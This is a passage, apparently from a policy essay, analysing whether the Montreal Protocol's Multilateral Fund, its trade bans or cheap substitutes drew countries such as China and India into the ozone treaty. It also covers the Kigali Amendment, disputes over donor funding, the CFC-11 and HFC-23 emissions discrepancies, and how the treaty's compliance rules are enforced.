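The Fund does not pay lost profits to firms that convert, but its HFC rules allow payment for "lost profit" when a chemical factory closes or reduces production. They also allow compensation for workers who lose their jobs, a cost that negotiators had removed from the proposed list in 1990.

The Fund does not pay a converting firm for profits it might have earned with the old chemical. The firm must also cover any higher running costs itself once the transition period ends. The Fund assumes that the firm will stay in business and sell much the same product.

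The Fund also has no category for a country's lost growth. A government cannot claim for the factories it would have built without the treaty, and the cut-off dates exclude many factories that firms did build later. Under the 1990 list, evaluators choosing projects should consider how to avoid "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues", but the list does not make either a cost that the Fund will pay. Nor can a country claim for lost influence or standing, which are likely to be among the main concerns of a state that falls behind in an AI race.

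These omissions were easier to accept because recipients kept the benefits the chemicals had provided. After a conversion, the country still has refrigerators, air conditioning and foam, and usually the factories that make them. Kelly cites the World Bank's 1993 *World Development Report*, which argued that ozone-depleting chemicals were not central to any economy and that many had substitutes at modest cost. Paying a foam maker's extra running costs for two years can be enough because the company still has a workable business afterward.

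However, recipients did not necessarily catch up with the countries that developed the substitutes. Chemical companies in developed countries did most of the research, and some of the Fund's money paid for patents and royalties. A developing country could convert all its factories and still depend on foreign companies for the next generation of chemicals.

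## Did the money bring countries in, or did trade bans and cheap substitutes?

China and India joined the Protocol within two years of the London meeting, as one would expect if the promise of money persuaded them. But in the same years, the treaty's bans on trade with non-members were coming into force and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Any of these, alone or in combination, could have persuaded a government to join.

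A government that considers only its own country's interest will join if

H + S + T > C

For each country, C is the cost of giving up the chemicals, H is the harm to its own people that its cuts prevent, S is the trade loss it avoids by joining, and T is the payment it receives. For example, a country might have C = 100, H = 20, S = 50 and T = 40.

| What the country faces | Gain from joining | Cost of joining | Decision |
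|---|---|---|---|
| Neither payment nor trade bans | 20 | 100 | Stays out |
| Payment only | 60 | 100 | Stays out |
| Trade bans only | 70 | 100 | Stays out |
| Both | 110 | 100 | Joins |

This country needed both the payment and the trade bans to join, so it makes little sense to ask what share of its decision was due to money. But the bans do lower the payment needed to win it over, from just over 80 to just over 30.

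Cheaper substitutes reduce C. If C falls to 65, the trade bans alone are enough to bring the country in, but the payment alone is not. At 55, either alone would be enough. Below 20, the country would join without any inducement.

The trade loss also depends on who else has joined, since a ban on trade with members does little harm when there are few of them. Suppose S is proportional to the share of the country's trading partners that are members, reaching 50 when all of them are. With a payment of 40, the country joins once more than 80 percent of its partners have, but with a payment of 60, it joins once more than 40 percent have. So donors who pay some countries to join early also increase the pressure on the others, including those that receive no money.

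### The case for the money

The best evidence that the Fund brought countries in comes from comparing the 1987 treaty with the 1990 London text. The 1987 treaty already contained trade bans and a ten-year delay for developing countries, and China and India would not join on those terms. The London text required them to give up CFCs completely instead of cutting their use by half, yet they accepted it. Since their obligations had become more expensive, something else must have improved enough to outweigh the added cost. The Fund was the most obvious improvement, and both governments had asked for one in 1989.

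The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) supports this account. It describes the London commitments on money and technology as a critical factor in getting more states to sign, and the prospect of help with technological change as an attraction for China.

Membership also grew quickly once the Fund existed. Fifty-four parties attended the London meeting in 1990. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, according to that year's OECD study of the treaty's trade measures. Some of this growth had nothing to do with money, because several new members, such as Croatia and Slovakia, had not existed as states in 1990.

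Governments' statements during a negotiation are weak evidence of what they would have done without payment, because a country that hopes to be paid has a reason to say it will otherwise stay out. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the bargaining, concludes that developing countries did not exploit their relatively strong position in negotiating side payments. If so, they settled for less than they could have obtained, perhaps because they bargained badly, or because they had other reasons to join that made a longer fight over money seem pointless.

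The two texts are also hard to compare because the parties strengthened the trade measures in London. Under the 1987 treaty, only developing-country members had to stop exporting controlled substances to non-members in 1993. The London amendment extended this ban to all members, including the industrialized countries that made most of the chemicals. A government reading the new text in 1990 would have found a better offer for joining and harsher trade penalties for staying out.

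### The case for the trade bans

Article 4 of the Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members at the beginning of 1990, and to stop exporting the chemicals to them at the beginning of 1993. Later in 1993, members also had to stop importing from non-members certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol cans. A non-member could avoid the bans if the members agreed that it was obeying the treaty's controls.

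How much this hurt depended on the country. One that made no CFCs would eventually be able to buy them only from other non-members. One with its own factories could still supply its home market but would have fewer and fewer customers abroad. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's accession in 1992 partly to a shrinking trading market and partly to the promise of payments.

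The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls the trade bans the main incentive for countries to take part and comply. He argues that the threat of a ban was credible because members of the Protocol had their own reason to carry it out. Sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them as well as the target, so a government threatened with them may suspect a bluff. But if members cut their production and went on trading with non-members, factories would move to countries outside the treaty. The members would lose the business, and the emissions would continue. A trade ban limited this "leakage", so members gained from imposing it even if it didn't change any other country's decision.

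Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A country that missed its Kyoto target could lose the right to trade emission permits. But excluding a large seller would raise the price for buyers, and excluding a large buyer would reduce sellers' income, so some members would always have a reason not to enforce the penalty.

A credible threat may never have to be carried out. Barrett gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus. President George W. Bush lifted the American tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

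In this account the Fund plays an important supporting role. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, argues that the payments left developing countries no worse off for joining, while the trade threat made them worse off if they stayed out. The payments also made the threat legitimate. Punishing poor countries for refusing an expensive treaty would look like coercion and could start a trade war, but punishing them is easier to defend when someone else has offered to pay the treaty's costs.

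Taken literally, this account implies that the trade bans were unnecessary for developing countries. If T covers all of C, a country will join as long as it gets any benefit from its own cuts. The bans matter only where T is less than C. This was often the case, because the Fund paid only the costs that donors had agreed to, which excluded a converting firm's lost profits and a country's lost growth. A government that cared a lot about those losses would have needed another reason to join.

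It is hard to test whether the trade bans supplied that reason. Barrett writes that the restrictions never had to be imposed. Since the bans took effect on schedule, he presumably means that no important country stayed out long enough to suffer much from them. That would have happened if the threat had worked perfectly, but also if the Fund or cheap substitutes had already persuaded everyone.

The bans were also narrower than the negotiators first intended. The 1987 treaty anticipated a further ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. Experts judged this unworkable, and the parties never adopted it. A country that mainly exported electronics therefore had less to fear from the bans than one that exported refrigerators.

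Despite these difficulties, Barrett and others were still recommending narrow, binding climate agreements in a January 2024 Project Syndicate article, based on the Montreal model and enforced through trade measures.

### The case for cheap substitutes

Many economists think countries joined because joining became cheap. *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?* (2021) briefly argues that a low-cost substitute for CFCs appeared quickly and gave countries an economic reason to cooperate. It cites two works in support, including a 1994 paper by Barrett, who evidently sees no conflict between this explanation and the one about trade. In a footnote to the 2008 article, Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty unusually favorable, since the damage from ozone loss was large and the cost of substitution was modest.

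The industry's structure helped because governments could control supply by regulating a few firms. The Stimson Center cites one count of only 15 companies making the chemicals when concern about the ozone hole began. Barrett notes that the same firms were best placed to develop the replacements. The treaty created markets for the new chemicals as it closed the markets for the old ones.

According to Inside Climate News, CFCs had come off patent by the late 1980s and no longer earned DuPont large profits. The company had already researched replacements and could make money by commercializing them. Rabe (2026) describes a division among chemical companies over the treaty's adoption and later expansion. Some firms, including major American ones, were patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in a treaty that restricted trade in the old products and subsidized the purchase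 of new ones.

Once the treaty was in place, the parties moved from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out in less than three years, and CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, according to Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2021).

Dugoua's main finding, however, is that the treaty's restrictions on CFCs triggered a substantial increase in research and innovation on alternatives, which weakens the idea that substitutes were a separate cause. Barrett describes how this worked. The treaty's expert panels, whose members came largely from the industries concerned, reported on which alternatives were available. The parties then tightened the limits, and companies learned that a new substitute was likely to bring a new phase-out and therefore new customers. Wide membership made those future markets larger, so the countries that joined helped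 to lower the costs that influenced whether countries joined.

Substitutes that were profitable for DuPont could still be expensive for a refrigerator maker in India. In 1990, consultants' lowest estimate of the cost to all developing countries was $1.8 billion over 10 to 18 years. Donors had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because by then the Fund had taken on additional chemicals and inflation had reduced the value of the money. Still, the cost seems to have been near the low end of what people expected in 1990. That was good for the donors, but it would still have been a significant expense for the recipients if they had been asked to pay it themselves.

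Governments had to decide whether to join based on the costs they expected, and the 1990 estimates for India differed tenfold. When costs are this uncertain, a promise to cover them is worth more to a cautious government than a fixed sum of the same average value, because the payment rises if the costs do. The Fund offered only partial insurance, since donors had to approve each claim and could decline to replenish the Fund. But it meant that China and India did not have to rely entirely on substitutes becoming cheap.

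### What the statistical studies can separate

Economists have also looked for patterns in which countries cut their emissions, which ratified the treaty, and when. In the earliest of these studies, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch (1994) examined national cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the Fund existed. They published a related article in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 1997.

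Sandler and Murdoch started from the theory of voluntary contributions to a public good, which predicts how much each country will do if it considers only its own benefit and takes what others do as given. Richer countries should contribute more, and so should countries whose people care more about the good. In the 1994 paper, they found that national income and two measures of these preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts. The same variables helped explain which countries took part in the original treaty. Sandler and Murdoch concluded that the cuts were consistent with countries acting alone, and that the treaty may have been "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

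As a check, they applied the method to the Helsinki Protocol, a European agreement on sulfur emissions, and found a different pattern. They attributed this to sulfur falling more heavily on some places than on others. The difference makes it less likely that their method simply labels every environmental agreement non-cooperative.

The study supports Sunstein's point that the United States needed no inducement, for which Sunstein cites Murdoch and Sandler's work. It offers little evidence about the countries that held out, because the Fund did not yet exist and no developing country could have received money from it. And it does not show that the treaty was useless, even in the 1980s. Rich countries also had the strictest obligations and the most to lose from leakage, so a correlation with income could reflect any of these.

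In *Why Cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) modelled the decision to ratify with a probit, which assumes that a government ratifies if an unobserved net benefit is above zero. An ordinary probit treats each country's choice as independent. Their "correlated" version lets the choices depend on one another, so they could test whether ratification by some countries made others less likely to ratify, which would suggest free riding, or more likely, which would suggest pressure from trading partners.

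Beron and colleagues rejected free riding as a reason for not ratifying, and they found little evidence that a country's largest trading partners influenced its decision. They concluded that most countries acted without regard to what others did.

That counts against the version of the trade argument in which pressure on a country grows as its partners join. But a country's largest trading partners were not necessarily the ones that sold it CFCs or bought its refrigerators, and the bans covered only those goods. A threat that all non-members faced equally would also be hard to detect this way. If every government joined partly because it expected to be cut off in 1993, their decisions might not follow those of particular partners.

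Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, studied when countries ratified rather than just whether they did. In the model, each government decides in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. One country's entry may also affect the decisions of others. Decisions are strategic complements if entry makes membership more attractive to the rest, which speeds up ratification, and strategic substitutes if it makes free riding more attractive, which slows ratification down. Wagner estimated the direction and size of this effect from the ratification dates, then changed parts of the model to see how different mechanisms could have produced it.

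The title of Wagner's (2011) work on the Montreal Protocol, *Strategic Complementarity in a Dynamic Game of Timing*, points to complementarity, meaning that countries encouraged each other to join. This need not contradict Beron and colleagues, because a government might respond to the total number of members, or to the size of the remaining CFC market, without paying special attention to its largest trading partners.

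Complementarity would fit all three explanations, so finding that countries followed one another does not by itself show why they joined. Each new member makes the trade bans more costly for countries still outside. More members also mean a larger market for substitutes and possibly lower prices, and donors had agreed to enlarge the Fund if more countries joined.

Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, later estimated a similar model from the ratification dates of global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. In their version, countries can leave as well as enter, and are uncertain how much they will gain when others ratify. In their simulations, mechanisms that strengthen complementarity (the gain to one country when others ratify) lead to full membership sooner. This result concerns environmental treaties in general and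 does not isolate the Fund's effect.

*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) examines how quickly countries ratified the Protocol's amendments. It uses a Cox model, which estimates how a given factor changes the rate at which countries that have not yet ratified do so. Countries that liberalized trade ratified faster. A World Bank working paper by the same economists, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (2023), covers regional trade agreements that include links to the Protocol. Their results suggest that access to markets can be a reward for joining as well as something to withhold. However, governments that open up to trade may also be more willing to sign treaties in general, and most countries in such a sample were already members of the original Protocol.

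None of these designs gives a separate estimate of the Fund's effect, and it is hard to see how one could. Donors offered money to every eligible developing country at the same time, so there is no similar group that was not offered it. A researcher could in principle compare countries just above and just below the per-person use limit for eligibility, but most developing countries were far below it, and probably too few were close to it for the comparison to be informative.

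### The Kigali Amendment as a later test

The Kigali Amendment on HFCs makes it somewhat easier than the London Amendment does to distinguish the effect of the money from that of the trade bans, because money has been available for years but the ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not begin until January 1, 2033.

The Fund's Executive Committee tied that money to ratification. Under rules it adopted in 2017 for the first HFC manufacturing projects, a developing country qualified only if it had ratified the amendment or sent a formal letter saying it intended to. A country that sent only the letter could get no further funding until the United Nations had received its ratification.

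By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Those 175 account for more than 92 percent of the world's population.

| By the end of | Parties that had ratified (approximate) | Some of those that joined in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | Mali, Rwanda, Germany, Britain, North Korea |
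| 2019 | 91 | European Union, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa |
| 2021 | 129 | Russia, Bangladesh, China, India, Turkey |
| 2023 | 154 | United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Egypt, South Korea |
| October 2026 | 175 | Thailand, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Israel |

China ratified the Kigali Amendment in June 2021 and India in September 2021, more than a decade before the trade ban was due to begin and more than a year before the United States ratified. In 1990 the two countries had faced an offer of money and an approaching trade ban at the same time. This time they could expect the money long before the ban. Their decision to join is some evidence that payment mattered, although manufacturers in both countries could see that their export customers were moving away from HFCs whatever the treaty required.

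Being eligible for a payment seems to have mattered more than its size. The Executive Committee settled the ceilings for its HFC grants only in December 2024, after about 160 parties had ratified. The sums since then have been modest for most countries. By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, an average of about $1.9 million each.

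Deadlines also seem to have affected when countries ratified. Ten hot countries that depend heavily on air conditioning, mostly in the Middle East and South Asia, do not have to limit HFCs until 2028, four years after other developing countries. India was the first of them to ratify. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates waited until 2024, and Saudi Arabia and Pakistan until 2025. Iran, Iraq and Qatar have still not ratified.

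Most of the other countries still outside are also developing countries that could qualify for money. They include Afghanistan, Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Jamaica, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen. War or weak government probably explains several of these absences better than a policy decision about refrigerants does. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan are also outside, but the Protocol does not class them as developing countries, so they cannot get money from the Fund.

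Some countries that receive nothing from the Fund also ratified late, including Italy and the United States in 2022, Spain in 2023, Malta in 2025 and Israel in 2026. Legislatures take time, so a late date is not good evidence that a government was holding out for a better offer.

Kigali is an imperfect test of whether payment can bring in a reluctant state. By 2016 every country already belonged to the Protocol and had an office to run its phase-out, and developing countries had received money from the Fund for years. Ratifying one more amendment was a much smaller step than joining the Protocol, as China and India did in the early 1990s. China and India may also have ratified Kigali partly because they knew the 2033 trade ban would take effect within the working life of the factories they were building.

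### How much credit the payments deserve

The evidence gives only an upper limit on how much participation the Fund brought about. The Fund cannot have bought the participation of the donor countries. It also cannot have had much influence on the developing countries that joined before the parties agreed to create it, although some of them may have expected the vague promises of 1987 to lead to funding. In UNEP's figures from May 1990, the developing countries still outside the treaty accounted for 8.1 percent of world consumption in 1986. That is the most that payment could have brought in, measured by chemical use at the time. That share included China and India, whose future growth was the main worry.

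Payment was probably necessary to bring in China and India, since they had refused looser limits without a fund and then accepted stricter ones with it. Payment alone is less likely to have been enough, because both countries also faced a broader export ban under the London amendment, and India faced a shrinking market. The case would be stronger with internal records showing how Chinese and Indian officials weighed the money against these other pressures.

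For small countries that imported all their CFCs, the trade bans may well have been enough reason to join. They had few factories to convert, and they stood to lose their supply if they stayed out. The Fund gave them another reason and made it easier to comply, but there is little evidence that many of them would have stayed out without it.

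## Have donors and recipients kept the bargain?

Every three years the parties set the Multilateral Fund's replenishment, the sum it will have for the next three years, and they have never failed to agree on one. By June 2026 the Executive Committee had approved $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, and 86 percent of those projects were complete, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

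Donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025, and the Fund paid out $3.9 billion over the same period. National plans run for years and the Committee releases their money in instalments, so the difference is not a measure of broken promises.

### What the donors have put in

Before each replenishment, the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimates how much money the Fund will need. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), except for the last row, which the Ozone Secretariat announced after the parties met in Kigali in November 2026.

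| Period | New contributions | Carried over, plus interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 466 | 74 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 440 | 36 | 476 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 400 | 70 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 438 | 70 | 508 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
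| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

For three decades donors contributed between $400 million and $526 million at each replenishment of the Fund. The real value of these contributions fell, since American consumer prices have roughly doubled since the mid-1990s.

Donors were less generous than the record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026 suggests. New contributions rose by about 11 percent, and nearly all the rest of the budget was money left from earlier periods, including much of the $246 million due in 2018 to 2020 that the parties had set aside for use after 2023. The budget for 2027 to 2029 is 28 percent smaller. The new money in it is down 32 percent to $360 million, the lowest figure since the Fund's first three years.

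Some donors have paid late or not at all. In the 1990s, Russia and other former communist countries, whose economies had shrunk badly, owed most of the unpaid contributions. Congress approves the American contribution year by year, so an administration can agree to a three-year total that it cannot guarantee.

Late payment is common elsewhere in the treaty too. All parties, including developing countries, pay into a separate trust fund for the secretariat and meetings. On April 30, 2026, they owed it $5.3 million, including $1.6 million for earlier years (Ozone Secretariat, 2026). The whole year's contributions came to only $5.4 million.

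A donor in arrears faces little formal pressure. The parties adopted nine decisions on compliance in November 2025, all of them about chemical limits, data or licensing rather than unpaid contributions.

### Was the 2026 sum too small?

TEAP first estimated the need for 2027 to 2029 at $1.28 to $1.76 billion. Its latest estimate, reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), is $1.23 to $1.69 billion. The agreed $695 million is 41 to 57 percent of the latest estimate.

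Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) records the objections donors had raised by July. Australia and the United States argued that the previous replenishment had far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates led to large balances, and the United States accused TEAP of costing "scenarios that are maximalist".

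Their objection was partly to TEAP's method. TEAP had calculated the cost of cuts from each country's baseline, the starting level for its HFC limits, and many countries use much less than that. It had also assumed that the 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would all ratify it, which it conceded was optimistic. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted an estimate based on actual consumption and on how much of its money the Fund had been able to spend in the past.

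China, Indonesia, Turkey and Lebanon replied that the replenishment should match the needs TEAP had identified. Cuba added that small countries have fixed costs, such as training, no matter how little of the chemicals they use, and that the money for their first HFC plans was already too little. In Kigali in November, Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked for an ambitious sum: "We start with resources, because everything else depends on them."

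The HFC baselines seem inflated. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, explains that each country's baseline includes an allowance equal to 65 percent of its older HCFC baseline, on the assumption that HFCs would replace HCFCs (EIA 2025). But developing countries were using, on average, only 41 percent of their HCFC baseline in the years used to set the HFC baseline. Of the 73 national HFC plans approved by late 2025, 61 let a country consume more in 2029 than it did on average from 2020 to 2022. Botswana's proposed target would let it consume more than twice its average for those years.

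Past spending also supports the donors' case. The Fund had $965 million for 2024 to 2026 and is carrying $335 million forward, so it used roughly $630 million, a little less than the new budget.

But the Fund could have spent more if the Committee had asked for deeper cuts. EIA called the underspending a missed opportunity, and calculated that the HFC projects approved by the end of 2024 would avoid emissions at the very low cost of about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The demands on the Fund will also grow. Most developing countries must cut HFCs by 10 percent at the start of 2029, a year after India and the other hot countries have to freeze their use. If many of these countries need to convert factories at the same time, $695 million could prove too little, even though $965 million was more than the Fund spent.

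### Should China still be paid?

The United States still participates in the Fund and has a seat on its Executive Committee for 2026. It objects most sharply to paying China. When the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, it voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country. It also required the Secretary of State to propose removing China from the treaty's list of developing countries.

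China is still on the list of countries that can take money from the Fund and have later deadlines. Countries qualified based on their use of the chemicals per person in the 1990s, and nothing in the treaty removes a country that has since become richer or built a large chemical industry. South Korea and Singapore are also on the list but do not take the money. China could in principle do the same and keep its later deadlines.

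The Fund's money matters most to the ozone layer when it goes to China, because China makes so much of the world's supply of ozone-depleting chemicals. American taxpayers understandably object to paying a country that now competes with the United States in most advanced industries, but donors who stopped paying would also give up inspections and some of their influence over the largest source of the problem.

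### What the recipients have delivered

Developing countries have stopped using CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, apart from exempted uses. They have also ended the controlled uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide. The Multilateral Fund reports that 510,094 tonnes of consumption and production, weighted by damage to ozone, have been eliminated since 1991.

Developing countries are ahead of schedule on HCFCs. Their latest reported consumption was 12,857 weighted tonnes, about 64 percent below the baseline. The treaty required cuts of 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025. On HFCs, the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all parties met their first targets, and that developing countries' production and consumption began to fall in 2023.

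EIA found exceptions: 14 of the 122 developing countries with usable data had exceeded their HFC baselines, two of them by more than 100 percent. Every year since 2014, developing countries as a group have also reported making more HCFCs than they consumed. The surplus has reached 19,976 weighted tonnes, enough for 1.7 years of use at the 2025 limit. Some of it may be in warehouses, but a surplus that large could also supply an illegal market after the phase-out.

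All these results rely on what governments report. Twice, measurements of the air itself have contradicted the reports.

### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

CFC-11 was once a standard chemical for making foam. Developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, apart from small exemptions, and after that the only expected emissions were leaks from old foam and equipment. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, while countries were reporting almost no production.

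The scientists had noticed that the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres was growing, which pointed to a northern source. Measurements in Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency then visited foam companies in China, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

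In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using wind models and measurements from monitoring stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. There were too few stations to locate the rest.

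Donors had paid China, through the Fund, to close its CFC factories and convert its foam makers, but firms there were now making and using a CFC. The extra 7,000 tonnes a year equals about a sixth of the annual CFC production that China had agreed to end for $150 million.

There is no good evidence that the Chinese government approved of this CFC-11 production, and its response suggests that it did not. It inspected factories, prosecuted offenders and expanded its monitoring. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and later measurements from Jeju and Hateruma showed that much of the fall came from eastern China. The Fund continued to pay China to phase out other chemicals.

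The breach went unnoticed for about six years, then ended within about a year of becoming public. The Fund's own checks had missed it. Inspectors can certify that a factory has dismantled its old equipment, but they learn little from this about a small illegal plant in another town.

### The gas that was worth more than the product

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. A tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but a plant can burn it cheaply.

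The UN's Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let factories in developing countries earn carbon credits for burning HFC-23. Companies in rich countries bought the credits to meet their own emission limits. Under the scientific estimate the scheme used, destroying one tonne of the gas earned 11,700 credits.

Take an imaginary plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, and suppose a credit sells for €10.

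| By-product rate | HFC-23 destroyed (tonnes) | Credits earned | Income from credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 150 | 1,755,000 | €17.6 million |
| 3 percent | 300 | 3,510,000 | €35.1 million |

Running the plant badly earns its owner another €17.5 million a year, and burning the additional gas costs only a small fraction of that. The owner can also earn more by making extra HCFC-22, whether or not anyone needs it. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* that HCFC-22 makers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling HCFC-22.

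The scheme's managers had partly foreseen the risk that plants would produce more HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it. They admitted only plants with a production history before 2005, and capped the HFC-23 eligible for credits at 3 percent of a plant's HCFC-22 output. Lambert Schneider's 2011 evaluation found that these limits were not enough, because two plants had produced more HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 when they could claim credits for it than when they could not. The European Union, the main buyer, banned the credits from its carbon market in 2013.

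The Kigali Amendment requires its members to destroy HFC-23 from their chemical plants as far as practicable, and the Fund helps developing countries with the cost. It has approved projects in Argentina and Mexico, and TEAP included one for India in its estimate for 2027 to 2029. Under the carbon scheme, if a plant produced *q* tonnes of HFC-23, and each tonne cost *d* to burn and earned credits worth *p*, the owner made a profit of *q*(*p* − *d*), which grew with *q*. A payment that covers only the cost leaves no profit, however large *q* is.

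The Fund's method also has a weakness, because an owner who earns nothing from burning the gas can save money by switching the burner off. The method works only if someone checks that the burner is running.

The checks are not working well. The amount of HFC-23 in the atmosphere implies annual emissions 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than reports and estimates from industry can explain, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). This gap is at least ten times the 938 tonnes of by-product emissions that developing countries reported to the Fund for 2024. China reported all 938 tonnes, while Argentina, India and Mexico reported zero. The zeros surprised the Environmental Investigation Agency because studies have found appreciable emissions even from plants with the best equipment.

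The gap opened around 2015, the year the carbon-credit market for HFC-23 ended. TEAP told the parties that it would be speculative to conclude that plants stopped burning the gas because the payments ended. It has found no new industry that could account for the emissions.

Governments have been less willing to confront this discrepancy than they were with CFC-11. In November 2025 one delegation wanted the scientific panels to examine it in eastern China in particular. Others objected to naming a region, and the parties removed the reference to eastern China. The Ozone Secretariat reports that a year later they asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

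### What happens to a country that exceeds its limits

The treaty's non-compliance procedure dates from 1992. A ten-member Implementation Committee, with two seats for each of five regional groups, reviews the data each party reports. If a country has exceeded a limit, the Committee asks for an explanation and a plan with dated targets for returning to compliance. It then recommends a decision to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

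The parties usually respond gently to non-compliance, as the cases from November 2025 illustrate. They closed Libya's case because the country was back within its HCFC limits. They invited Mali to submit either corrected data or a plan. They gave Tajikistan and Zambia until the end of March 2026 to respond and cautioned both about further measures. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had proposed to return to compliance on HFCs only by 2035, and the parties asked it to revise its plan once the Fund had approved money for its HFC phase-down.

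North Korea repeatedly exceeded the limits it had committed to for making and using HCFCs. The parties responded with the first trade suspension in the treaty's history, barring all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other members until it complies or they decide otherwise.

The parties took more than thirty years to impose such a ban, and they imposed it on North Korea, one of the most isolated countries in the world. North Korea makes its own HCFCs, so the ban cannot stop it from using them. The case is also awkward for the donors, because UN sanctions over North Korea's weapons programs had obstructed the delivery of equipment the Fund was to provide. The parties have never suspended trade with a major producer, and doing so would hurt many of the countries that would have to vote for it.

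### Why small, repeated payments help

Because the formal penalties are so weak, much of the pressure to keep the bargain comes from donors' ability to withhold the next payment if a recipient cheats. The gradual schedule also limits what either side can lose before it finds out that the other has broken its word. A country that closed all its factories in 1991 in return for a promise would have had little to bargain with if the money never came.

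Game theorists describe this as a repeated game. Suppose that cooperation is worth *v* to a country in each round, and that cheating brings it an extra *g* per round until the other side finds out and stops cooperating for good. The country values each future round at a fraction *δ* of the one before it. If the other side discovers the cheating after one round, honesty pays as long as

*g* ≤ *v* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

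With *v* = 10 and *δ* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 40, so the country will resist any temptation smaller than 40. If there is only one round, the country has no future benefits to lose, so it will cheat for any positive *g*.

Slow detection weakens the effect. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the country collects *g* twice and loses the benefits of cooperation a round later, so the largest temptation it will resist falls from 40 to just under 18. Six years, or two replenishment periods, passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its discovery.

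Neither side has behaved as harshly as this simple model assumes. When the CFC-11 emissions were discovered, the donors demanded reports and action from China but kept paying for its other phase-outs. That was probably wise, since they would have lost the cuts still to come if they had ended the relationship. When large balances went unspent, donors reduced the next replenishment but did not abandon it. Developing countries that think the new sum is too small can propose less ambitious HFC plans or, as a last resort, notify the parties that they cannot comply for lack of support.

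It is hard to tell a genuine response from an excuse. A donor that wants to save money can say that the Fund has too much, and a government that neglected its obligations can blame the donors. TEAP's estimates and the Fund's published accounts help because both sides argue from the same figures, even when they disagree about the method.

Each side will also have less leverage over the other as the work nears its end. TEAP expects the funding need to fall to $1.1–1.3 billion in 2030–2032 and $600–700 million over the next three years, allAfrica reports. The HFC limits are permanent, but a country that has received its last instalment can no longer lose funding by breaking them.

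## Were security and sovereignty at stake in the ozone case?

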